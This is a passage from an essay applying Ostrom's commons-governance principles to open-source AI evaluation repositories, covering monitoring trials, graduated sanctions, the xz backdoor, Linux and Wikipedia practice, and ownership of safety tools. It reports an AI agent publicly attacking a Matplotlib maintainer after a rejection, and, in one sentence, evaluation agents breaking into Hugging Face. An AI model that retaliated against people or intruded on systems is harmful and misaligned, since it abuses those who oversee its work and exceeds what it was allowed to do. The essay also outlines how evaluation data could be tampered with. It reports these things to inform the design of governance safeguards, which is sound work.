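Randomised trials can show whether monitoring itself improves a resource, which village case studies cannot. In *Adoption of community monitoring improves common pool resource management across contexts* (2021), Slough, Rubenson and colleagues report coordinated trials in six countries. They introduced monitoring in 400 randomly chosen communities and compared them with 347 others.

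The trials covered forests in Liberia, Peru and Uganda, groundwater in Brazil and Costa Rica, and surface water in Chinese cities. Purohit explains in a policy brief summarising the research that local monitors were trained and paid, reported monthly or quarterly for at least a year, and shared their findings through fliers or meetings. In five of the six countries, at least 80 per cent of the communities kept up the monitoring in every quarter.

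Monitoring reduced use of the resource and increased people's knowledge of it and satisfaction with it. Slough and colleagues describe these effects as modest. The effects were largest where overuse had been worst. Monitoring had no consistent effect on people's willingness to look after the resource; that willingness rose in Liberia and fell in Peru.

This is the best causal evidence for any of Ostrom's principles, and it suggests that an outside body can start monitoring in a community that has not organised its own. A government institute or a charity could do the same for a collection of evaluations. But the monitors were paid and most of the trials lasted about a year, so the results are weak evidence of whether unpaid reviewers would keep going for longer.

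Brazil was the exception, as few of the 80 communities there took up the monitoring. Purohit notes that the organisers had a weaker local presence and that their instruments did not work everywhere. *Understanding uptake of community groundwater monitoring in rural Brazil* adds that groundwater is hard to measure, and that communities were less likely to monitor it if their leaders or members found coordination difficult. An evaluation is more like groundwater than a forest, because nobody can see its condition without special equipment and some agreement on who will use that equipment.

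*Can community monitoring save the commons?* (Eisenbarth, Graham and Rigterink, 2021) describes the Ugandan trial, in which six people in each monitored village walked set paths into the forest every month, recorded signs such as cut trees and charcoal burning, and presented the results at a village meeting. The villages already had clear boundaries, graduated penalties and ways to resolve conflicts. Most also had regular patrols, but outsiders ran them, and almost half of the villagers surveyed found it difficult to judge even the size of their forest.

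The new monitors spread information. In their villages, 74 per cent of households said that somebody had measured the forest, compared with 28 per cent elsewhere. Yet overall forest use did not fall. Satellite images suggested that each monitored village saved about 450 square metres of forest inside the monitored area but lost an extra 12,600 square metres outside it. Eisenbarth and colleagues tentatively conclude that some villagers cut trees elsewhere because they feared getting caught. The saving inside the monitored area is uncertain because it was only on the edge of statistical significance.

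Reviewers of evaluations could similarly shift faults to places they don't check. If they always rerun a new test on the same well-known model, contributors will make sure the test works on that model and may not notice that it fails on others. Reviewers can reduce this risk by waiting until the test is submitted, then randomly choosing which model to run it on and which answers to read.

### The xz backdoor

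Monitoring also fails when the person doing it is the one who needs watching. For years a single volunteer, Lasse Collin, did nearly all of the upkeep of XZ Utils, a set of compression tools that most versions of Linux include. In 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began sending him useful patches. The next year, other accounts complained that the project was moving too slowly and pressed Collin to share control. He replied that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do, and reminded them that xz was an unpaid hobby. By 2023 Jia Tan could approve changes and publish releases.

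In February and March 2024, Jia Tan published two releases that contained a backdoor. It would have let anyone with a particular secret key run commands remotely on many Linux servers. Jia Tan had disguised the harmful code as test data for the compression software. The script that activated it was in the packaged releases but not in the public repository, where a reviewer would normally look.

Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the PostgreSQL database, found the backdoor by luck. He noticed that remote logins on his machine were taking about half a second longer than usual, traced the delay to xz and published a warning on 29 March. The backdoored releases had reached test versions of several Linux systems, but not the stable versions that most servers use.

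Collin had no spare time to check Jia Tan's work on xz, and nobody else was responsible for checking it. The project still nominally satisfied Ostrom's fourth principle, because Jia Tan, a contributor with a long record, was checking other people's work. Pre-approval would not have helped, since Jia Tan had spent more than two years earning trust.

An evaluation repository is vulnerable to the same kind of attack because it contains many large data files that nobody reads line by line. Someone could change a few hundred answers in one file to raise the scores of a certain company's models, and there would be no slow logins to reveal the change. Maintainers can make this harder by requiring two people to approve every release, building releases automatically from the public code, and asking contributors to explain how they produced each data file. These precautions require at least one more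 trustworthy person with time to spare, which Collin lacked.

### Why the first penalty is light

Graduated sanctions puzzled Ostrom at first. She had studied policing for 15 years and knew the economic argument that a penalty must outweigh the gain from an offence, even when the chance of getting caught is low. The first fine in many villages was far too small for that. She explains in Ingram and Hong's volume that the fine works mainly as information.

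A fine of a few pennies, as at Castellón, can remind an offender of the rule without driving away someone who broke it by mistake. If the guards ignored the offence, people who cooperate only as long as others do might stop, one after another.

To illustrate the argument about mistakes, suppose 100 contributors each submit a faulty test for the first time, 90 by honest mistake and 10 because they do not care. After a warning, an honest contributor has a 10 per cent chance of repeating the fault in the next submission, and a careless one has an 80 per cent chance.

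A project that bans people for a first offence removes all ten careless contributors but also loses the 90 honest ones. If it waits for three faults in a row, it removes six or seven careless contributors and loses about one honest one. Its reviewers then have to deal with about 24 more faulty tests, which takes nearly 50 hours at two hours each. That is a reasonable amount of work to keep 89 honest contributors, unless the reviewers are likely to miss several of those faults and one of them could hide a dangerous ability.

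Imposing penalties also takes effort. Somebody has to collect the evidence, write to the offender and deal with the reply, while everyone in the project benefits. Ostrom calls this a dilemma on top of the original one, because each member would rather leave the job to others. Even a reviewer who is sure that a colleague has cut corners may let it pass to avoid the unpleasantness.

### Laboratory tests of penalties

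Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992), in *Covenants with and without a Sword*, tested whether people would pay to punish one another, and whether it did any good. Eight players divided tokens between a safe market, which paid 5 units for each token, and a shared pool. If the group put a total of X tokens in the pool, it earned 23X − 0.25X² there. Its gain over the safe market was therefore

18X − 0.25X².

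The group's gain is greatest, at 324 units, when it puts in 36 tokens in total. But players who look after only their own earnings will put in eight tokens each, or 64 in all, and the gain falls to 128 units, about 40 per cent of the maximum. The players could see the group's total after each round, but they could see how much each person had put in only where the experiment allowed fines.

Some groups could talk, some could pay a fee to fine another player, and some could do both. The table shows how much of the possible gain they achieved when each player had 25 tokens to invest.

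| What the players could do | Share of the possible gain | Share left after fees and fines |
|---|---|---|
| Neither talk nor fine | 21% | 21% |
| Fine one another | 37% | 9% |
| Talk once | 55% | 55% |
| Talk repeatedly | 73% | 73% |
| Talk once and adopt their own system of fines | 93% | 90% |

Players who could fine one another but not talk ended up worse off than players who had no fines. They fined one another so often that the cost exceeded the benefit, and some of the fines appeared to be revenge. The groups that agreed on a plan and chose to back it with fines did best, partly because they rarely had to fine anyone. Only a few groups made that choice, and they may have been more cooperative to begin with.

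Later experiments suggest that talking plays a larger role. In *Swords without covenants do not lead to self-governance*, peer punishment did not increase cooperation or the yield from the resource, and players who could talk did not need punishment. Ostrom also worked on the research described in *Communication trumps penalties in new study of social-ecological systems* (2010), in which players moved figures around a screen to collect tokens from a shared supply.

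Outside enforcement can work less well than letting people talk. Cárdenas, Stranlund and Willis ran a similar game in ten Colombian villages in 2000. In five villages the players had no rule but could talk to each other, while in the other five they faced a rule that set the best level of harvesting, with a one-in-sixteen chance of inspection each round. The players under the rule harvested more than those who could talk. A project that bans undisclosed errors but checks only one submission in 16 might likewise gain more from a monthly call in which reviewers discuss their mistakes.

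Unlike the experiments above, the laboratory game in *Graduated sanctioning, endogenous institutions and sustainable cooperation in common-pool resources* (van Klingeren and Buskens, 2024) directly compared light-first penalties with heavy ones. Players faced either strict penalties or penalties that depended on how often they had broken the rules before. The experimenters imposed the type of penalty on some groups and let others choose it. Graduated penalties worked better in the long term, while penalties that the players had chosen had a less clear advantage.

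This supports Ostrom's fifth principle more directly than the village studies do. In those studies, seven of the 19 failures also had graduated sanctions. But laboratory players cannot leave the game and return under a new name, and they have no reputation outside it.

People may also fail to match penalties to the severity of a violation unless a rule requires it. Balafoutas, Nikiforakis and Rockenbach (2016), in *Altruistic punishment does not increase with the severity of norm violations*, staged acts of littering in public and watched how bystanders reacted. Bystanders were no more likely to punish the worse violations, and they worried more about retaliation from the people who committed them. A volunteer reviewer might similarly correct a beginner's formatting but hesitate to accuse a well-known researcher of hiding a bad result. A written scale of penalties helps because it makes responding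 to the researcher a duty instead of a personal attack.

### How open projects respond to bad work and bad conduct

Many open projects already have such a ladder for how members treat one another. The Contributor Covenant, a code of conduct that Coraline Ada Ehmke first published in 2014, added enforcement guidelines with its second version in 2020. They have four steps:

1. *Correction.* The offender gets a private written warning that explains what was wrong, and may have to apologise publicly.
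2. *Warning.* For a single more serious incident or a series of them, the offender must also avoid the people involved for a set time.
3. *Temporary ban.* A serious violation, including sustained bad behaviour, leads to a ban from the community for a set period.
4. *Permanent ban.* This is for a pattern of violations, harassment of an individual or aggression towards a group.

The graduated sanctions closely match Ostrom's description, but they cover insults and harassment, not careless tests or misleading scores. A polite contributor could repeatedly submit broken scorers without receiving even the first sanction.

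The best evidence on bad work comes from Zhou and Ianchenko, whose study of Linux treated defects as pollution. They collected the 60 most recent discussions on the kernel's mailing list in which a maintainer had formally rejected a patch. They removed seven about patches rejected in the past and labelled the other 53, all from 2025. A discussion could have several labels.

Maintainers most often suggested a fix, in 22 of the 53 discussions. In 20 they said the patch did not suit the subsystem's wider aims, in 14 they objected to its style, and in 13 they found a logical mistake. Twelve discussions were labelled "bad faith", which covered rejections based on who had sent the patch. In one of these, a maintainer recognised a change he had already had to undo once and refused to accept any more like it. Another maintainer accused a contributor of "malicious compliance" and told him to work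 on a different part of the kernel.

Zhou and Ianchenko conclude that Linux makes heavy use of graduated sanctions. Their figures show that maintainers often respond gently, but suggesting a fix is help with the work, not a penalty. They did not follow the same contributors over time, so they could not show that penalties rise with repeated violations. Only one of the two researchers read each discussion, and the sample leaves out patches that maintainers ignored.

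The heaviest penalty they describe applied to an entire university. In 2020, Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota submitted several deliberately faulty patches to the Linux kernel under false names to test whether reviewers would notice. In April 2021, after another member of the same research group sent patches of doubtful value, the senior maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman refused all further contributions from the university and began removing its earlier ones.

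Kernel developers then reviewed 435 of the university's earlier changes. The Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board reported in May 2021 that the great majority were sound and that 39, about 9 per cent, needed fixing. The researchers apologised and withdrew their paper. The board asked the university to have an experienced developer check its patches before submission. By the end of 2021, maintainers were again merging patches from a university address. In 2022 the kernel project published guidelines that require researchers to get developers' consent before experimenting on them.

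The ban skipped every lower step and punished people who had done nothing wrong. It also made the kernel's own developers spend a great deal of time on review. Still, it was harder to evade than a ban on the accounts that sent the faulty patches, because a university cannot replace its name in minutes the way someone using a false name can. The university also had a reputation that gave it good reason to negotiate.

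Wikipedia shows how a harsh or impersonal first response can put off new volunteers. The number of active editors on the English-language site grew quickly until 2007 and then fell. *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System* (Halfaker, Geiger, Morgan and Riedl, 2013) found that newcomers were still arriving with good intentions, but other editors were rejecting more of their work. Newcomers whose first edits were rejected were less likely to stay. Experienced editors were increasingly using semi-automated tools that let them undo an edit and send a standard warning in a few seconds.

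The tools kept out vandalism, and the study could not show that they alone caused the decline. But when TeBlunthuis, Shaw and Hill (2018) repeated the tests they could on 740 other wikis, hosted by Wikia, they reproduced the earlier findings on newcomers.

*Defense Mechanism or Socialization Tactic?* (Geiger, Halfaker, Pinchuk and Walling, 2012) reports an experiment that compared Wikipedia's usual warnings, written in an institutional voice, with warnings in which an editor gave a name and took responsibility for the rejection. The personal warnings did much better on a range of measures of newcomers' later behavior. This suggests that an evaluation repository that uses an AI model for first reviews could help newcomers by having a person sign the first rejection each of them receives. At two minutes each, doing this for 50 newcomers a year would take less than two hours.

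### A ladder for a safety tool

The table shows how an evaluation repository might combine these lessons. It starts with a contributor who ran a new test but left a result showing a fault in the scorer out of the submission.

| What happened | What the project does | How the contributor recovers |
|---|---|---|
| First undisclosed faulty result | A named reviewer writes privately, explains the rule and asks for the missing logs | Supplies the logs and corrects the scorer |
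| Second within a year | Adds a public note to the affected test and requires complete logs with later submissions | Three submissions in a row without a hidden fault |
| Third, or a first altered log | Suspends the contributor for three months and rechecks their earlier tests | Returns with a colleague who reviews each submission |
| Altered logs after a suspension | Bans the contributor permanently and tells users which scores to distrust | May appeal once a year |
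| Leaked held-out test items | Ends the person's access that day, retires the items and finds out how the leak happened | May return to open work if the leak was an accident |

The first sanction applies only to contributors who hide a fault. If contributors faced a penalty for every broken scorer, they would have a reason to hide the ones they found. Someone who reports a fault in their own test should be thanked, even if the test has been giving wrong scores for a year.

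Volunteers who are disciplined should have a way to return to the project, because it still needs them. The experiment in *Learning from regulatory failure* supports this. Student groups created wiser enforcement systems when they received guidance based on Ostrom's principles for restorative justice, which aims to repair the harm and bring the offender back.

Rechecking old work takes the most time of any step. Rechecking one contributor's ten tests might take a reviewer 20 hours, so the project could start with a random few. If those are sound, it can stop sooner than the kernel's developers did.

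The last row does not use graduated sanctions because a first leak does as much harm as a fifth. A warning could only prevent later leaks, and by then there may be nothing left to protect. The project should therefore end access at once as a precaution, before it knows whether anyone is to blame, and decide on a punishment later. It can trace a leak by giving each holder a copy with slightly different wording. This fails if the leaker paraphrases the questions, so limiting the number of holders is still the better protection.

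The more severe sanctions are weaker when contributors can easily create new identities. A banned contributor who can return under another name loses only the trust earned under the old one. If reviewers relax their checks after about 20 hours of good work, the contributor can regain that trust in roughly 20 hours. The project can make bans more effective by reviewing newcomers closely for longer, but this also means more work for honest newcomers, and Jia Tan was willing to spend far more than 20 hours earning trust.

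### When the contributor is an AI agent

Ostrom's explanation of light penalties assumes that the offender will remember the warning and has a standing in the community to protect, but an AI agent may have no such memory or standing. In a dispute at Matplotlib, a volunteer-maintained Python graphing library, even a mild response went badly.

In February 2026 an agent calling itself MJ Rathbun sent the project a change meant to speed up some of its code. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the pull request because the project wanted a human to be responsible for each contribution and had set the task aside for newcomers. The agent then published a blog post that accused Shambaugh by name of prejudice and gatekeeping. It later posted an apology. Shambaugh described the episode in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The agent's operator later said anonymously that they had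 given it little supervision.

Closing a pull request is about the lightest sanction a maintainer has. Here it exposed the maintainer to public abuse, while the agent had no job or reputation to lose. In a Spanish irrigation district, it was the offender who risked his reputation, because he had to go on living among the people who had caught him. If maintainers come to expect such attacks, some will hesitate to reject an agent's work, much as the bystanders worried about retaliation over litter.

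One incident cannot show how agents usually respond to rejection, but the apology shows that an agent can change its behaviour after an objection. The change may not last, because an agent that starts its next session without a record of the warning will repeat the offence. Its operator can also run 20 copies that never received the warning.

A project can deal with this by putting its rules in a file that coding agents read before they start work, so every copy gets the information a light penalty would have given it. It can also require each agent's account to name a responsible person, and count all offences by that person's agents together on one ladder of sanctions. An operator who runs 20 agents would then reach the third step after three undisclosed faults in total, not 60. Operators who give false names can still escape the sanctions, so the project has to rely on checking the work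 itself in those cases.

### Appeals and forks

Even people who helped to write a rule may later disagree about what it means. Under Ostrom's sixth principle, a community should have a quick, cheap and local way to settle such disagreements. She adds in Ingram and Hong's volume that the rest of the community should know the outcome. People who were not involved can then learn from each decision what the rule means.

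When a Linux contributor argues with a rejection, the argument serves as a kind of informal appeal to the maintainers. In the discussions that Zhou and Ianchenko labelled, maintainers stood by a contested rejection 13 times and gave way four times without a committee or a vote. In eight discussions, a maintainer asked for the objection to stay attached to the patch if anyone resubmitted it, which saves the next reviewer from starting afresh. Participants cited the project's formal rules in only two discussions.

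The weakness of this method is that the person who made the decision also hears the complaint. A second maintainer could hear it instead without much extra work. If a repository rejects 20 submissions a month, contributors appeal against six and each appeal takes half an hour, the project spends three hours a month on appeals. At the Linux rate, it would reverse one or two of those six decisions. The appeal command in Inspect Evals' register partly addresses this weakness, but it does not guarantee that someone else will read the appeal.

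Disputes over evaluations are often easier to settle than disputes over water because the evidence stays available. If a contributor says that a scorer is accurate and a reviewer disagrees, they can draw 50 answers at random, have a third person grade them without seeing the scorer's grades, and count the differences. If they agree beforehand how many differences would be too many, the result should settle the dispute.

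Evidence cannot settle a disagreement about what the test should measure, such as whether a refusal counts as a wrong answer. The project can avoid taking sides by reporting both scores under separate names. This takes almost no extra work if the logs record refusals, and it removes a common reason to fork the test.

Without a trusted way to settle such questions, a community can split. Zhou and Ianchenko give an example from electronic waste recycling in the United States, where the campaign group BAN withdrew from talks on a standard called R2 and created a rival certificate, e-Stewards. The two standards take incompatible approaches to exports, and no shared body exists to decide between them. Rival versions of a safety test would likewise leave governments with incompatible standards and no shared body to choose between them.

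Some forks do end a dispute. In late 2014, leading contributors to Node.js, software that runs JavaScript on servers, were unhappy with how the company Joyent was managing the project and released their own version, io.js. The two sides reunited under a new foundation in 2015 and combined their code. Maintainers could combine two versions of an evaluation in much the same way after a year apart. But to make the scores from that year comparable, someone would have to rerun the models, and companies might already have withdrawn some of them.

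## Who makes the rules, outside permission and nested organisation

The contributors who started io.js objected to how one company ran Node.js, and an appeals procedure would have left that company in charge. Under Ostrom's third principle, most of the people bound by a project's rules can help change them. Volunteers who work on safety tools rarely have this power, because a company or a government usually owns the repository. They also depend on AI companies for permission to test models, and on other groups for the software their tools are built on.

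### From founder control to written constitutions

A new project on GitHub starts with one owner who holds every power, including the power to decide who may merge changes and to withdraw that permission at any time. Several large projects have moved away from this arrangement. Debian's members began a transition in 1997 that ended in annual elections. Python's developers elected a five-member steering council in 2019, after the language's creator stepped down, and at most two of its members may work for the same employer. But Linus Torvalds still makes the final decisions on Linux after 35 years.

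*Patterns in the Transition From Founder-Leadership to Community Governance of Open Source* (Noori, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) covers 637 GitHub repositories with a governance file, a public document that sets out who decides what. It compares the earliest version of each file with the latest one available in 2022. The researchers used software to split the text into statements and identify the role, the action and the strength of each rule. In "the committee must approve the budget", for example, the role is the committee, the action is approving, and "must" makes it an obligation. The method comes from a grammar of rules that Ostrom developed with Sue Crawford.

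The average file covered 3.46 categories of role at first and 3.95 later. For actions, the average rose from 3.86 to 4.46. Later files were longer, which explains part of the increase, but smaller gains of about 0.2 remained when the researchers compared equal numbers of statements. The rules also spread more evenly across roles. The researchers measured this with entropy,

H = −Σ p log₂ p,

where p is the share of statements about each role. A file that divides its statements equally between two roles has an entropy of 1, and one that divides them among four has an entropy of 2. The average rose from 1.78 to 1.87, roughly the difference between an equal division among 3.4 roles and one among 3.6.

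Rules about oversight bodies grew from 1.6 to 2.7 per cent of the total, while the share about project leaders did not change significantly. Permissions such as "may" outnumbered prohibitions by about 40 to one. Noori and colleagues conclude that communities tend to add to their first constitution instead of rewriting it, so early decisions last.

This is weak evidence that the communities gained power. In more than half of the 637 repositories, both versions of the file dated from the same day, which left only 279 that could show change. A governance file can also be detailed and still give one company control over every decision. The researchers studied what projects wrote, and acknowledge that practice often differs. They did not test whether projects that shared power lasted longer.

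Frey, Keegan and Krafft (2019), in *Designing for Participation and Change in Digital Institutions*, suggest a stricter test based on Ostrom's work. They ask whether a project has a "constitutional layer", meaning rules about who can change the rules and how. Suggestion boxes, ticket trackers and non-binding polls do not count, because the owner can ignore them. The same is true of most of what volunteers can do on GitHub, such as opening an issue or commenting on a plan.

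Volunteers often resist formal rules. Boehm, in *The emergence of governance norms in volunteer-driven open source communities*, studied KDE (which makes desktop software), the Free Software Foundation Europe, and Wikimedia (the movement behind Wikipedia). In 2016, news that some KDE members were drafting a vision statement set off close to 350 messages, and some contributors left in anger. Coordinators at the Free Software Foundation Europe first saw a draft code of conduct in May 2016 and took until October 2017 to adopt it, without substantial changes. Boehm found that communities that put off writing rules develop unwritten ones, which newcomers cannot look up and established members can use to block decisions they dislike.

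### Oligarchy in wikis

In the early twentieth century, the sociologist Robert Michels proposed an "iron law of oligarchy": as a voluntary organisation grows, a small group of early members takes control and begins to pursue its own interests. Shaw and Hill (2014), in *Laboratories of Oligarchy*, tested this on 683 of the largest wikis hosted by Wikia, using every edit from 2004 to April 2010. If Michels was right, three things should happen as a wiki gains contributors:

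- It becomes less likely to appoint new administrators.
- Existing administrators do more of the administrative work, even allowing for the total amount of it.
- Administrators undo more of the work of experienced contributors.

All three predictions held on average. Each increase of one log unit in the number of registered contributors multiplied the odds of a new appointment by 0.81. If these are natural logarithms, a wiki that grows tenfold multiplies its odds by

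0.81^(ln 10) ≈ 0.62,

a fall of 38 per cent.

The result on experienced contributors is the most worrying, because they were neither vandals nor beginners. But the study does not show that administrators were protecting themselves. A wiki with enough administrators needs fewer new ones, and a larger wiki may have more disputes in which an experienced editor is wrong. Some of the wikis also stayed much more democratic than others, and Shaw and Hill could not explain why.

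*Deconstructing written rules and hierarchy in peer produced software communities* (2022) points out that it is less certain whether open software follows the same path. Anyone can edit most wikis, but only maintainers can merge a pull request, so power in a code repository is concentrated from the start. Such projects can still succeed. One person made all the major decisions in most of the successful SourceForge projects that Schweik and English studied.

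For a safety tool, the bigger danger is a small group of maintainers who all work for the same employer, especially one that sells AI models. Python limits its council to two members per employer, a simple precaution that a safety tool project could copy.

The tool's maintainers would also have to decide who gets a vote. The irrigators of Valencia voted on rules that bound them, and by the same reasoning an AI company could claim a vote on the tests that others will use to judge its models. But a company that helps decide whether a refusal counts as a pass has a stake in the answer. Contributors could vote on working rules such as review deadlines and leave scoring rules to a panel on which AI companies' staff are a minority.

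### When a company or a government owns the repository

NVIDIA hosts garak, Microsoft hosts PyRIT and the British government hosts Inspect. Contributors to these tools can propose changes, argue for them and fork the code. Each tool's owner appoints its maintainers and can overrule them.

The sale of Promptfoo shows what contributors can and cannot influence. Promptfoo is an open tool for evaluating and red-teaming applications built on language models, and the company behind it sold services to large businesses. OpenAI (2026) announced on 9 March that it was acquiring the company, subject to the usual closing conditions. Promptfoo's repository page now describes the project as part of OpenAI, so the deal has gone through.

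The founders made a reasonable case for the sale. In *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI*, Webster and D'Angelo expected it to bring more resources and access to research on the models themselves. They had 23 staff, and about 130,000 developers used the tool each month. They promised that the tool would stay open source and keep supporting models from many companies. D'Angelo also promised to keep accepting contributions, according to CRN's *OpenAI Bets On AI Agent Security With Promptfoo Acquisition*. The repository page is consistent with these promises. It still carries the permissive MIT licence, invites contributions and lists Anthropic's models among those the tool can test.

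Critics worry about what the owner may do later. TinyFish, a software vendor's newsletter, argued that developers had valued Promptfoo because it belonged to no AI company. It noted that the tool's default red-teaming grader already ran on OpenAI's GPT-5, and that OpenAI had announced no separation between the open project and its business platform. Copying the code would be easy, but persuading 248 contributors and the tool's large corporate users to move would be much harder.

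Whoever owns the repository chooses the default grader, which works as a rule for everyone who does not change it. If GPT-5 graded answers written in the style of OpenAI's models slightly more leniently, those models would look safer in thousands of tests. There is no evidence that this has happened, and users can choose another grader.

OpenAI also has a commercial reason to favour its own services. Its documentation page *Red teaming* recommends Promptfoo as the open tool and offers a managed service for business customers who need more coordination and reporting. The company could put its best new features into the paid service and let the open tool fall behind without breaking any of its promises.

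Neither OpenAI nor Promptfoo's founders mentioned asking contributors about the sale, though the founders thanked them. Contributors had no vote before the sale either, since Promptfoo was already a company with investors. The sale changed the owner's interests, because OpenAI makes some of the models that people use Promptfoo to test.

Anthropic handed development of Petri, a tool in which one AI model questions another, to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that works on AI evaluation. It did this so that people across the industry would see Petri's results as neutral. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*, reported the transfer on 8 May. Anthropic made the decision itself, so users gained a more neutral host but no say in how it runs the tool.

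A government has some advantages as a host. It does not compete with the companies whose models it tests, and it can pay engineers to work on a tool that has no customers. Allaire's *Case Study* (2024) presents Inspect as a way to encourage collaboration on safety testing, particularly within the public sector. By June 2026, more than 240 people had contributed to Inspect and other governments' institutions had adopted it, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook*.

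Ministers can change an institute's priorities without consulting the people who contribute to its software. In February 2025 the British government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Inspect, the institute's testing software, survived the change, but a volunteer who wanted the institute to pay for better tests of bias would have had no vote on the new priorities.

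### Permission to test a model

Ostrom's seventh principle protects users from outside authorities, such as the Canadian officials who overrode the fishers of Port Lameron. For people who test AI models, the most important outside authority is often the company that made the model. Anyone may run an open tool, but most of the strongest models are available only through a company's own service. Users have to accept the company's terms, and they cannot continue their tests if it closes their account.

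The comparison with irrigators is loose, because a company controls access to the model being tested as well as the freedom to organise. Its interests also differ from a government's, since it can lose sales if a test shows that its model is dangerous, while a state may have little reason to care how farmers share water.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) found that leading companies' terms prohibited independent research into most of the sensitive flaws in their models. The terms deterred attackers, but honest researchers also feared that they could have their accounts suspended or be sued for publishing their findings. None of the seven developers in the study gave outside researchers comprehensive protection. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Stanford HAI, 2025), a policy brief on the same work, also reports that companies' policies often discouraged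 independent research.

Longpre and colleagues proposed that companies offer a safe harbour, a promise to protect people who test in good faith and follow agreed rules. It would protect researchers from lawsuits if they reported flaws responsibly. It would also protect their access, with independent reviewers helping to decide who qualified. Researchers need both protections, because a company that has promised not to sue can still end a study by closing an account. A volunteer project is especially exposed if all its trial runs go through one account. The Federation of American Scientists also published a proposal for Congress to support independent safety research.

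Companies and lawmakers had granted only some of this by late 2026. HackerOne (2026), the security company involved in the Python rewards, published a standard safe harbour for AI research in January. CyberScoop reported that it was meant to build on a 2022 Justice Department policy against charging good-faith security researchers under the main federal anti-hacking law.

The fullest account of new legislation is *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026), from disclose.io, a project that campaigns for legal protection of security researchers. It covers ten bills in seven states, and four of the bills were already law as of 24 August. It is mainly about people who use AI to test other systems, but the filters it discusses can also block prompts from a red-teaming tool.

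| Measure | What it offers testers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| HackerOne's safe harbour | Authorisation and legal protection from companies that adopt it | Other companies have no duty to adopt it |
| Justice Department policy | Prosecutors should decline good-faith cases | Researchers cannot enforce it, and companies may still sue |
| Exemption in copyright law | Researchers may bypass technical locks in good faith | It is no defence under other laws, and was up for renewal in autumn 2026 |
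| Ten state AI bills | They create no new liability for researchers | None contains a safe harbour |
| FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress | Nothing specific to security research | It could override the states' laws |
| Draft guidance from NIST, the US standards agency | It advises developers to offer a safe harbour | Developers may ignore it |

disclose.io thinks the state laws could make testing harder indirectly. Most of them require large developers to plan for catastrophic cyberattacks. Developers respond by restricting requests that look like hacking, but their filters often cannot tell a tester from an attacker. The laws give them another reason to refuse when in doubt. disclose.io is careful to call this last step an inference, since the companies were already refusing such requests before the laws existed.

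A case from July 2026 shows how such filters can obstruct legitimate work. After OpenAI's evaluation agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, investigators tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked them. They instead used an open-weight model, one whose files anyone can download, on their own machines. Testers of open-weight models do not depend on an account that a company can close, but they learn little about the stronger models that companies keep to themselves.

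Connecticut's law comes closest to a solution. It defines a cyberattack as access without authorisation or beyond what the owner authorised, so a test the owner has approved is not a cyberattack. But the law does not require an AI company to let the tester use its model.

People who get access tend to have institutional backing. NIST's draft suggests giving "verified organizations" early access to models that are good at finding security faults. The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion article from June 2026, argues for licensing private testers and observes that even METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, three of the best-known independent groups, depend on whatever access they can negotiate. Licences would help such professional groups but could leave unpaid volunteers at a greater disadvantage. A repository's host might do better to negotiate one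 agreement with each company covering all the repository's approved contributors, much as an irrigators' association deals with the state for its members.

### The Cyber Resilience Act and open-source stewards

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, sets security requirements for software and connected devices on the European market. It gives lighter duties to a separate group, open-source software stewards, which it defines as organisations, other than manufacturers, that give sustained support to open software intended for commercial use and keep it viable.

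The Act requires a steward to write down a security policy, cooperate with the authorities and report certain exploited faults and serious incidents, but it does not allow the authorities to fine stewards. It places no duties on people who only contribute code to someone else's project, which removes a possible reason for volunteers to stay away.

The Act places more duties on companies that sell products. A manufacturer that finds a security fault in an open component of its product must tell whoever maintains the component and share any repair it has written. This gives legal force to a small part of Ostrom's second principle, since a company that profits from an open component must contribute something in return. Manufacturers had to start reporting actively exploited faults in September 2026, and most of the other duties apply from December 2027.

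How the Act applies to a safety tool depends on the host and the product. A nonprofit such as Meridian Labs might count as a steward if businesses use its software commercially. OpenAI would more likely count as a manufacturer if it sold a product containing Promptfoo. Both roles' duties cover security, not accuracy. A company that discovers a scorer marking wrong answers as right does not have to report it under the Act unless the fault also makes the software insecure. The Act also does not give anyone permission to test a company's model.

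### The Linux chain from contributor to Torvalds

Ostrom's eighth principle, nested enterprises, had the weakest association with success in the review by Cox and colleagues. But she intended it for large systems, and Linux is one of the largest in open software. According to Zhou and Ianchenko, 6,773 people contribute to it in a year, and no single person could read everything they send.

A contributor to the Linux kernel emails a patch to the maintainer of the relevant subsystem, such as networking or a family of graphics cards. The maintainer reviews it and passes accepted patches up the chain, sometimes through another maintainer for a larger area. Much of Linus Torvalds's job is deciding whose judgement to trust. He selects from what the top maintainers send him and publishes a new version every two to three months.

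| Layer | Who decides | Who pays | Who repairs a break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributor | The contributor chooses what to propose | Usually an employer, sometimes nobody | The contributor should correct the patch |
| Subsystem maintainer | The maintainer accepts or rejects patches and sets local standards | Often an employer | The maintainer gets the author to fix the fault, or removes the change |
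| Torvalds | He decides what enters each version | The Linux Foundation, largely from companies' fees | He can undo any change, whoever approved it |

Each subsystem can set standards that suit its risks. Maintainers of critical parts move slowly and insist on small changes, while the maintainer of a driver for one old printer can be more relaxed. A large subsystem can also split into smaller ones with their own maintainers.

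The kernel's developers keep a public file that lists who looks after each part and what condition it is in. "Supported" means someone is paid to look after the part, "Maintained" means someone looks after it, and "Orphan" means nobody does. A collection of evaluations could easily copy this. A government choosing between two tests of deception would then know whether anyone was likely to repair them.

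Zhou and Ianchenko also see good evidence of collective choice in Linux, partly because contributors sometimes persuade a maintainer to reverse a rejection. That is a low standard, since the maintainer can still refuse. They describe the adoption of the kernel's code of conduct as bottom-up too, but Torvalds merged it in 2018 after little public discussion. Linux supports the claim that layers can divide up an enormous amount of checking better than it supports the claim that people in the lower layers need a vote.

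The person at the top is a single point of failure, a part whose loss stops the whole system. When Torvalds took a break in September 2018, Greg Kroah-Hartman finished the version in progress, so the top layer could function without him for a few weeks, at least with an experienced deputy ready to step in.

### The Inspect family

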